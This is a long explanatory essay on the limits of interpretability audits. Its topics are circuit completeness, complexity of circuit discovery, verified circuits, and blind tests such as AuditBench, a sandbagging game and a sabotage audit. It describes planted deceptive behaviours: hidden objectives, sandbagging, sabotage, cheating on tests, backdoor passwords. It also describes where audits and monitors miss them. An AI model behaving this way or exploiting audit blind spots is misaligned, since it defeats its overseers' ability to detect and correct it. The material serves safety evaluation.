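Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) discovered the backup heads in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They had found three heads that copy the right name to the output in sentences like the one about Mary and John. To check for similar heads they had missed, they removed all three at once, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. They searched again with those three removed, found others that had taken over, and added the eight with the largest effects to their circuit.

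GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 9 × 10¹⁵ groups of 11. Wang and colleagues did not have to test those groups, because they already knew which three heads to remove. The backups would have been difficult to recognise from their behaviour in the intact model. Four of the eight behaved much like the main heads, but one attended more to the wrong name and copied that instead.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. They did not know whether the redundancy occurred beyond this case. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* later found similar compensation in several models and on ordinary text, so auditors should expect it elsewhere.

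The discovery led Wang and colleagues to define completeness as a test. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit and F the average preference for the right name. For every subset K of the circuit, the difference

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. In the "Paris" example, the circuit that contains only head A fails. When K is head A, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, but the model still has head B and scores 1.

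The finished circuit had 26 heads, which form 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets and then each class of heads with a similar role, and all the differences were small. They then built subsets one component at a time to make the difference as large as possible, and found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full preference of 3.56. The circuit was therefore incomplete, which the random tests had not revealed.

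Matching the model's output was an even weaker test. The full circuit's score differed from the model's by 0.46, while a simpler circuit without the backup heads differed by only 0.1. An auditor using this measure would have chosen the simpler circuit, even though it was missing more heads.

Even a circuit that passes the test for every subset can leave out relevant parts. Niels and Iván point out in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that removing components can make an incomplete circuit complete. For example, suppose heads A and V each add 1 to the output and head W subtracts 1. The whole model scores 1, and so does A alone. Without A, both the model and the empty circuit score 0. The circuit containing only A therefore passes, although deleting V from the model would lower its output to 0 and deleting W would raise it to 2. Adding V to the circuit makes it fail, because the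 circuit then scores 2 while the model scores 1. GPT-2 small contains heads like W, which lower the score of the correct name.

The result also depends on the components and prompts the researchers choose. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads and left all the MLPs in place. Removing every MLP after the first made the model unable to do the task, so a circuit of all the relevant neurons and heads would be larger. They also tried prompts with an extra sentence that repeats the right name, so both names appear twice. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences, and they could not fully explain the mechanism.

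### Which circuit questions are hard?

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is usually called tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. P is the class of these problems, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ. If they do, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem.

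In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) defined a range of circuit questions for MLPs and worked out how hard each is to solve computationally. They distinguished local questions, about known inputs, from global ones, about every possible input.

| Question | Known inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Which set of at most u neurons reproduces the output on its own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
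| Which set of at most u neurons changes the output when removed? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Which set of at most k neurons carries the output to another run when patched? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Which set of at most k neurons overlaps with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron it cannot do without? | Polynomial time | Unknown |
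| Which neurons are active on all of one set of inputs and none of another? | Polynomial time | Unknown |

NP-complete problems are NP-hard but in NP, so a proposed circuit is easy to check. For a coNP-complete problem, a "no" answer is easy to check. For example, one group of k neurons whose removal changes the output proves that the output is not robust, but proving that it is robust seems to require ruling out every such group. Σ₂ᵖ problems are probably harder still. A proposed circuit that is meant to work on all inputs comes with no quick way to check it, because an untested input may break it. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, even for one known input. The hardness results all assume that P and NP differ.

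The proof for sufficient circuits uses a network that represents friendships in a group of people. Suppose we want to know whether the group includes four people who are all friends with one another. The network has one neuron for each person and one for each friendship. A friendship neuron activates only if the neurons for both people are active, and the output activates only if at least six friendship neurons are active. Four people form six pairs, so a circuit with 12 neurons (the input, the output, four people and six friendships) can produce the output only if those four people are all friends. A fast way to find the smallest sufficient circuits would therefore also be a fast way to find groups of mutual friends. That problem is easy for groups of four, but it is NP-complete when the size of the group can grow with the network.

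Accepting an approximate answer does not always help. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, for every network, a sufficient circuit within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and none can meet every percentage margin above the smallest size that a user might set. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm. Ruling out randomised algorithms that are usually right takes a somewhat stronger assumption, since randomness might in principle make hard problems easier. These results do not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that always returns a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

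Restricting the search to shallow networks does not help either, because the network of friends has only four layers. Most of these problems remain hard even when the depth, the number of inputs and outputs, the size of the weights and the size of the circuit are all small. No algorithm for them can run in time that is exponential only in those quantities and polynomial in the size of the network. This result depends on a separate assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which means roughly that no algorithm can always find k mutual friends among n people within a time given by some function of k times a fixed power of n.

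The tractable questions are less useful for coverage. A circuit with one known essential neuron may contain any number of irrelevant ones and omit every backup. Adolfi and colleagues argue that searches that delete one component at a time are well suited to finding such circuits, which would explain why these searches often give interesting results without finding minimal circuits. Finding neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not another is fast but requires someone to supply both sets, and an auditor who doesn't know the secret password can't supply inputs that contain it.

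Even if an auditor knew every neuron and weight, finding an input that triggers a hidden behaviour could be intractable. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that finding the smallest change to an input that changes a model's output is NP-complete for MLPs but takes polynomial time for decision trees.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

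Many finer estimates of difficulty relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is now known to be false. ETH said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each can be true.

In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, in proportion to n log log n/√(log n), which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it separately. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that one result that depended on ETH was that no algorithm can find k mutual friends among n people in time f(k) × n^(o(k)), for any computable function f.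 Circuit searches can encode that problem, so the same kind of bound applied to them, but it also depended on ETH and is no longer supported.

The theorems by Adolfi and colleagues do not rely on ETH, and P versus NP remains open. ETH would have implied FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1] but does not disprove it.

The new algorithms will not make circuit searches faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT solvers already use.

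### From the worst case to a trained model

A hardness theorem shows that no fast algorithm works on every network, but it doesn't determine how long a search would take on a particular trained model, which may look nothing like the networks constructed for the proof. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

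Researchers can translate any NP-complete question in the table into a logical formula and give it to a good existing 3-SAT solver, which may succeed even though the worst case is hard. The problem of finding sufficient circuits over all inputs belongs to a higher complexity class, so this approach is available only if the formula can grow enormously.

Redundancy makes some of these problems easier and others harder. If a model has 1,000 circuits for the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one of them, but removing the behaviour requires disrupting all 1,000.

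A search can also be tractable in theory but too slow in practice. Testing every triple takes polynomial time, but by the calculation above it would take more than five years per prompt. An exponential search can be fast if the set is small. Testing every combination of 20 suspicious heads takes about a million runs, or 17 minutes at 1,000 runs per second, though 40 heads would take 35 years. Such a search could give an auditor a definite answer about redundancy within a short list, but not about a backup that the list omits.

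### Circuits with a proof

In ordinary circuit searches, researchers test a circuit on a finite set of inputs and assume it works on similar ones. The proofs by Hadad and colleagues cover every input in a continuous range. For each proof, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input and use verification software to bound the difference between their outputs.

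Researchers usually test a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero or to its average activation, but a circuit that works with those values may fail with others. Hadad and colleagues also require a circuit to provably work with every set of activations that the excluded parts could have on some input in a given range.

The experiments compared verified circuits with circuits that the same greedy search found using sampled inputs. The components were neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and image filters for CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (images for guiding aircraft on the ground).

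| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held across the range | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Average time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled searches took less than a second on average, but most of their circuits failed somewhere in the range. The verified circuits all held and contained about one to three more components on average. The sampled searches had probably discarded components that mattered only on inputs they had not tried. In a similar test of the excluded activations, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages held across the range.

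### Why the smallest circuit is not the most complete

Researchers usually prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand. Hadad and colleagues define four levels of minimality and illustrate them with the toy network mentioned earlier, whose output should equal the input x₂. Its six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. The network also combines the six results with ⊕, so pairs of equal values cancel.

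- A quasi-minimal circuit contains at least one component it cannot do without. The first five components qualify, because removing the first one breaks the circuit.
- A locally minimal circuit breaks if any single component is removed. The first three components qualify, although removing the second and third together leaves a working circuit.
- A subset-minimal circuit contains no smaller working circuit. The second and fourth components qualify, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂.
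- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest of all. The first component qualifies by itself.

Stronger guarantees that a circuit is minimal usually take more checks. With 10,000 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 14 checks, while repeated greedy passes that end in a locally minimal circuit could take up to 50 million. Each check may also be a slow verification problem.

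A single greedy pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The toy network fails this condition because the first component works alone but not with the second added. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined test of inputs and excluded activations is monotonic if two conditions hold: the range for the excluded activations covers the whole input range, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in that range can also occur on a single input.

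Redundant components can violate that last condition. If two neurons always have the same activation, no input can set one to 0 and the other to 1, but mixing activations from two inputs can. The guarantee is therefore least reliable in the parts of a model most likely to contain backup components.

None of the four levels measures coverage. The cardinally minimal circuit above leaves out four pairs of components, each of which can produce the same output. To remove a behaviour, a developer needs what Hadad and colleagues call a blocking set, a group of components whose disruption breaks every working circuit. In the "Paris" example, either head alone is a working circuit, so the smallest blocking set contains both.

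If the test is monotonic, the smallest set that overlaps with every blocking set is a smallest working circuit, and the smallest set that overlaps with every working circuit is a smallest blocking set. Hadad and colleagues used this relationship to search for the smallest circuits. They checked possible blocking sets of up to three components, which gave a lower limit on the size of any working circuit, and some of the circuits they found matched that limit. For a model with 10,000 components, the same search would involve up to 170 billion groups of three.

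A developer may accept a blocking set that is larger than necessary, as long as removing it does not damage useful behaviour. Finding such a set is more realistic than listing every relevant component, but the developer still has to show that removing it blocks the unwanted behaviour on untested inputs.

### Proofs about the whole model

Another approach is to prove a statement about the whole model and use interpretability to shorten the proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tries this on small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. With four numbers per list and 64 possible values for each number, a brute-force proof has to run the model on 16.8 million lists. Someone who understands how the model compares the numbers can cover many lists with one argument.

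Such a proof has to account for the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 unexplained terms can each change the output by up to 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, they will typically add up to about 1, but the proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues found that the accumulation of such errors was a key obstacle. This strictness helps with coverage, though, because a missed mechanism weakens the proved result instead of going unnoticed.

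The result is a lower bound on accuracy, so the model can still fail on rare inputs. A proof that the model is right on 99.9% of the 16.8 million lists would allow nearly 17,000 errors, all of which could come from a backdoor.

A developer could also try to map the inputs on which a model is safe. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, study how to find every region of a network's input space where a given safety property holds. This problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so they estimate the safe regions from samples and provide a probabilistic guarantee.

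Their method uses tolerance limits, which bound the share of a population that lies beyond the most extreme value in a sample. For example, if 3,000 random inputs from a region all produce safe outputs, we can be 95% confident that at least 99.9% of the region is safe. This is the same zero-event bound, applied to a region instead of a stream of conversations. The method can identify large areas of mostly safe behaviour, but the remaining 0.1% could contain the password.

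None of these methods is close to providing a guarantee for a frontier language model. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification software is still limited for state-of-the-art models, and their verified circuits averaged at most about 66 components. Text also poses a problem because a small range around a prompt's numerical representation may contain no other prompt, whereas a small range around an image contains many slightly different images. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so each step of a proof about all of them would have to cover a vast number of prompts.

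## How often do audits find behaviours that were planted?

Even without a proof of coverage, researchers can measure how well a whole audit works. They train a hidden behaviour into a test model, ask auditors who don't know what it is to investigate, and count how often the auditors find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can calculate recall. This measure also covers steps that a test of a single tool leaves out, such as choosing prompts, interpreting results and deciding what to report.

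*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post, describes an AI agent Anthropic built to hold hundreds of probing conversations with a model. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, a recall of 70%, but with only ten behaviours the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. It also produced many transcripts that looked concerning, which a person had to review.

### The hidden-objective game

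In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published the results of a game in which four teams of researchers investigated a model with a secret objective. The model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For instance, it recommended bottled water too often. Three of the four teams detected the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Kocher, West and colleagues note in *Diff Mining* (2026) that not every team succeeded, even with tens of researcher-hours.

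Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. The teams couldn't narrow this range by playing again, because they then knew the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so Anthropic gave the same game to an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

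If the runs are independent, at least one of ten agents should succeed about 75% of the time, but the pooling process still has to pick out the right answer. Interpretability tools and the data search were key to the agent's successes. Anthropic used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours range from flattery, which appears in most conversations, to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, it is harder to elicit a confession from one model than from the other.

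The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. In every run it could chat with the target model, and in most it also had one other tool. At the end it could submit up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each of the 13 tool configurations was run 16 times on each target model, for a total of 11,648 runs.

| Tool added to chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
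|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a vector meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Petri | Provides conversations that an automated auditor has already held | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | Supplies the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | Has the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | Has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

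In the last three rows, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. An earlier March 2026 blog post by Sheshadri and colleagues gave a rate of about 37% for chat. They later found an error in the training data for some models, retrained those models and repeated all the experiments.

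The test is generous because it allows ten guesses and counts a run as a full success even if only one is correct. Such a run has a precision of only 10%, and in a real audit someone would have to investigate the nine false leads.

The averages also combine models on which the tools performed very differently. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents. Its overall average was 58%, which implies a rate of about 31% on models trained on conversations. On the conversation-trained models that resist confession more strongly, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

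Detection rates also depend on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but the habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. An auditor can compensate for a low rate by repeating the audit. At 17 in 64, five independent runs would find the behaviour at least once about 79% of the time. But if the agent never tries a prompt that triggers the behaviour, further runs of the same kind won't help.

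### Mixed results for interpretability tools

Five of the tools use the model's internals. The SAE tool lists active latents with descriptions. The logit lens translates activations from a middle layer into the tokens they would predict. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The other two steer the model with vectors, one intended to increase honesty and the other to encourage confessions.

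On document-trained models with the weaker resistance to confession, these five tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same weaker resistance. On models with stronger resistance, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Activation oracles and the confession vector helped most, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

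Interpretability tools helped much more with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation in discussions of specific laws. In the blog post's results for one type of model, activation oracles raised the success rate from 0% to 88%. In the corrected results, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. The SAE tool listed latents about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But the tools that generate prompts for prefilling and text completion did slightly better than activation oracles, with 15 successes each, and didn't need access to the model's internals.

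None of the interpretability tools helped with a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. User sampling with generated prompts found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models that resist confession less. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. The SAE tool took the 50 most active latents per token on 50 generic prompts, so like other ranked lists it could omit latents for situations absent from those prompts.

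### Why good evidence often did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output without the agent and found that tools could reveal strong evidence without improving the audit. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the problem is that the agent underused good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-completion tool, the agent never used it. With that tool, it found some behaviours in only about 15% of runs, although the version with generated prompts found them reliably.

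Misleading evidence also distracted agents from better ideas. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and agents pursued these false confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, and missed behaviours that ordinary questioning would have found.

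An auditing agent can see relevant evidence and still miss the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE tool listed latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the cheating.

These losses multiply. If a tool would reveal 90% of behaviours, but the agent uses it properly half the time and interprets 60% of the evidence correctly, the tool helps the agent find only 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27% of them. More capable agents may lose less, and the agent in these tests ran on a small model that newer ones outperform.

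### Later improvements and a doubtful denominator

A tool may score poorly because of how its idea was implemented. Honesty steering was the worst tool in AuditBench, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that calculating and applying the vector differently raised success rates from 35–39% to 83–91% on the same models. However, these were all document-trained models, which are the easier half of the benchmark.

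Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) use planted behaviours to train an auditing tool in *Introspection Adapters*. They train hundreds of versions of one base model with known behaviours, then train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that makes each version describe its own behaviour. The adapter should do the same when added to a model outside this training set. On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool. Text completion scores 58.0% in the corrected AuditBench results, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

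Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a copy of the model from the hidden-objective game. Across 100 questions, the model revealed 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and two without it. But the adapter never revealed the model's objective, which was to raise its reward score. Recall was therefore 31% for the biases and zero for the objective. The adapter also often reports behaviours from its own training that the model does not have.

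Even when behaviours are planted, it can be unclear how many there are to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models under rules fixed in advance. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B model. Only seven passed. An audit that found only those seven behaviours would have a recall of 54% by the official list, but 100% if we count only behaviours that the models clearly show. In their own tests, Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of their main models, which use Llama, show their behaviours more than a model not trained to show them.

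### The sandbagging game

Some audits look for hidden capabilities instead of hidden habits. Sandbagging is when a model hides what it can do, for instance by failing a test of dangerous skills that it could pass. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which a team examined five models for sandbagging. Two were sandbagging on some tests and three were benign.

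In the first phase, the detectors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. They correctly classified one of the five models, a sandbagger. They also flagged all three benign models and wrote that they would deploy only the remaining model, which was also a sandbagger. They gave a 95% chance of sandbagging to one benign model that was essentially a copy of a small model they already trusted.

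In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. They trained a model on one correct answer to a test and checked whether its score on the whole test jumped. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed and helped to clear one benign model, but they now judged the sandbagger they had caught earlier to be benign, so they classified only two of the five models correctly. Their recall for sandbaggers was 50% in both phases, and their total improved because they raised one fewer false alarm.

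The detectors ran out of time to try the same training on the second sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised the model's score on a cybersecurity test by 35 percentage points. However, a benign model also improved by 10 points on a science test, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. The training is more reliable for revealing what a model can do than for showing whether it was hiding that ability.

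The detectors' best evidence in the first phase came from probes, simple classifiers trained to distinguish a model's activations when it is told to be honest from those when it is told to be dishonest. One sandbagger had clearly raised probe scores on many tests. But the probes did not work on the other sandbagger, and they reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, so the detectors did not rely on them.

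After the game, the researchers applied public SAEs to the two sandbagging models. Some of the most active latents related to programming errors, hedging and refusal, which could have raised suspicion. Relative to the original model, a latent for acknowledging possibly incorrect information was also more active on tests than in ordinary chat, but it was not among the most active. The original model's most active latent also related to refusal, so the same evidence could have caused a false alarm. The researchers disagreed about how much SAEs would have helped, and they already knew which models were sandbagging when they did this analysis.

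Shenoy and colleagues later found some signs of sandbagging in both sandbagging models. Their adapter mentioned sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about these models, compared with 15.8% for models that misbehaved in other ways. It did not describe the specific pattern of sandbagging in either model.

Taylor and colleagues decline to give a detection rate or statistical guarantee. They had ten models, including those in a practice game, and one group of detectors, who could not repeat a game once they knew the answers. Even if the detectors had caught both sandbaggers in the main game, a true recall as low as 22% would have produced that result 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). This calculation also treats the two models as a random sample of possible sandbaggers, which they were not.

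### A blind test of a real audit procedure

Anthropic tested a short version of its pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that one researcher, working with an automated auditor, classified all five correctly within two hours. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the benign models.

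On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had held conversations in which the other two clearly sabotaged tasks, and it almost always noted this in its summaries of those conversations. It lost the evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into one report and a set of average scores. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

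This is encouraging evidence that audits can catch obvious sabotage, because the audit caught even the saboteurs that acted destructively in under 1% of tests on ordinary users' coding tasks. But Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the models to hide their sabotage, so the result is only weak evidence about whether an audit would catch a model that hides it.

### Comparing a model with its base

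An auditor who has the base model can look for what fine-tuning changed, as Shone and Dunlap did with neurons. This is called model diffing. Kocher and colleagues run both models on ordinary web text and calculate, for each possible next token v after a context x,

Δᵥ(x) = (tuned model's score for v) − (base model's score for v)

They then count how often each token is among those whose scores rise most. A model trained on documents about baking may favour "cake" even in unrelated text. One pass over the text found tokens related to about a third of the biases planted in test models, without the auditor having to suspect any of them beforehand. The choice of text still matters. Some behaviours that depend on the language of the question showed up with a multilingual collection but not with general web text.

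Other methods compare the models' internals. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) trains one dictionary on both models and favours directions that differ between them. On ten test models, it found latents that cause the new behaviours. It did better than other SAE-based methods and about as well as methods that don't use dictionaries.

A latent that appears only in a dictionary for the tuned model may come from the new text used to train the dictionary rather than from a change in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a remedy. Researchers train an SAE on the base model, then continue training it on different combinations of model and text. They attribute a latent to fine-tuning only if it appears with the tuned model and the tuning text together.

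Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning could help reveal a secret password, because fine-tuning may leave traces of it in the weights even if no test prompt contains it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it matches the directions that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to. The paper presents this score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

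Diffing can also find real differences but miss the planted behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Both methods found that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither found the assumption.

### Are natural behaviours easier or harder to find?

Planted behaviours may be easier to find because researchers usually create them by briefly training a model on one subject. Such training changes a small and readable part of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours from ordinary training could be more diffuse. Kocher and colleagues found that an earlier diffing method worked less well when the tuning data also contained unrelated text. Their own method did better than the earlier one at every mixture they tried, but they still had a base model for comparison.

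Shenoy and colleagues tested this concern more directly with two planted behaviours. The adapter reported them in 22% and 26% of answers when they were added to the model after the adapter was trained, but in only 8% and 10% when they were already in the model during the adapter's training. A behaviour from pre-training would resemble the second case, so results for recently added behaviours probably overstate this method's recall.

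The auditors in these tests also had an advantage, because they knew that the researchers might have planted something. In AuditBench, they knew that every model had exactly one behaviour to find. Sheshadri and colleagues had also tuned their tools on versions of six of the 14 behaviours.

Planted behaviours may also be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers often train test models to resist discovery, and an ordinary model may have had no such training. Taylor and colleagues point out that a real sandbagger might have to work out when and how to underperform, and an auditor could notice this in its written reasoning. Their test models had learned the policy directly and did not need to reason about it. In Anthropic's sabotage test, even the benign models misbehaved more than the company's released models. If the three saboteurs had been compared with released models instead, the automated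 auditor would have caught them all without human help.

Auditing tools have also found behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic's agent for probing conversations found a "spiritual bliss" state that Claude 4 models tended to drift into, and both methods in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* found undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini. The tools are therefore useful outside artificial tests, but their recall on such behaviours is unknown because nobody knows how many they missed.

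The arguments on both sides are plausible, and the size of the difference probably depends on the behaviour. AuditBench shows how much the type of training can matter, since the same tool had a recall of about 85% on half of its models and 31% on the other half. Quoting the 58% average for a new model would assume that its behaviours resemble an equal mixture of those in the two halves.

Discoveries after release offer a rough check on an audit's recall. If an audit finds eight behaviours in a real model and users later find two that it missed, its recall was at most 80%. It could be much lower, because users may not have noticed everything it missed.

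## What follows when an audit finds nothing?

When an audit finds nothing, a hidden behaviour becomes less likely, by an amount that depends on how often the audit finds the behaviour when it is present. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous behaviour, so the chance for any one model is 10% before the audit. If the audit has a recall of 50%, it misses 50 of the 100. It also finds nothing in the 900 models without the behaviour. Of the 950 models with a clean result, 50 have the behaviour, or 5.3%.

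In general, let p be the probability before the audit, r the recall, and f the rate of false alarms on models without the behaviour. After a clean audit, the probability is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The example assumed no false alarms. If auditors wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless models, only 720 of the 900 would get a clean result, and the probability that a model with a clean result is dangerous would be 50/770, or 6.5%. An audit that flagged harmless and dangerous models at the same rate would leave that probability at 10%. Lowering it from 10% to 0.1% requires a recall of about 99%, even without false alarms.

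Auditors rarely know their recall precisely. Anthropic's agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, which gives a confidence interval of 35% to 93% for its recall. If the probability that a model has such a behaviour was 10% before the audit, a clean result could leave it anywhere from 0.8% to 6.7%.

### Several clean results

If three methods each have a recall of 50% and their misses are independent, all three will miss a behaviour that is present one time in eight. Three clean results then lower the probability that the behaviour is present from 10% to 1.4%. But if all three methods miss the same behaviours, the second and third results add nothing, and the probability stays at 5.3%, where it was after the first.

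Most real cases are probably somewhere in between, because some behaviours are harder to find than others. The AuditBench tool had 85% recall on half of the models and 31% on the other half. If a hidden behaviour is equally likely to be easy or hard to find, and repeated runs are independent within each group, three clean runs reduce a 10% probability that the behaviour exists to 1.8%. Using the tool's 58% average recall for every run would give 0.8%, less than half that figure. A behaviour that the first run misses is probably one of the harder ones, so the next run is less likely to find it.

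Auditors can reduce the number of components that all their methods miss by combining methods that rely on different evidence, such as searching with test prompts and comparing the model's weights with those of its base version.

### The hope of listing every feature

If an audit's recall is below 100%, clean results can never reduce the probability that a network contains a dangerous feature to zero, but a complete list of its features might. Researchers could check that nothing on the list is dangerous, and might also catch problems that nobody had thought to look for. This approach is called enumerative safety. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues describe it as the most promising path they see to saying that a network won't perform certain harmful behaviours. The paper describes superposition as a clear challenge to this approach, because overlapping features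 are hard to identify and count.

Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, later explained in *Circuits Updates* (2024) why such a list could remain very incomplete. A dictionary with 13 million features included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimates that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, most of them rarer. He compares these missing features to dark matter, since they may be the vast majority of all features and, without major breakthroughs, effectively impossible to find. He leaves open whether dictionary learning could become efficient enough to reach many more of them.

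Olah also considers these features less important because they are uncommon, but a safety auditor can't dismiss them for that reason.

Even if 13 million features were 1% of the total, a dangerous feature would not necessarily have a 1% chance of being in the dictionary. A model that deceived users every day would probably use fairly common features, which the dictionary would be much more likely to contain. The chance could be far below 1% for a backdoor that almost never activates. An auditor therefore needs to know which features a dictionary tends to miss as well as how many.

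Even with a complete list, auditors would still face the problem of reading it, including combinations of features that each look harmless.

### Can interpretability provide high reliability?

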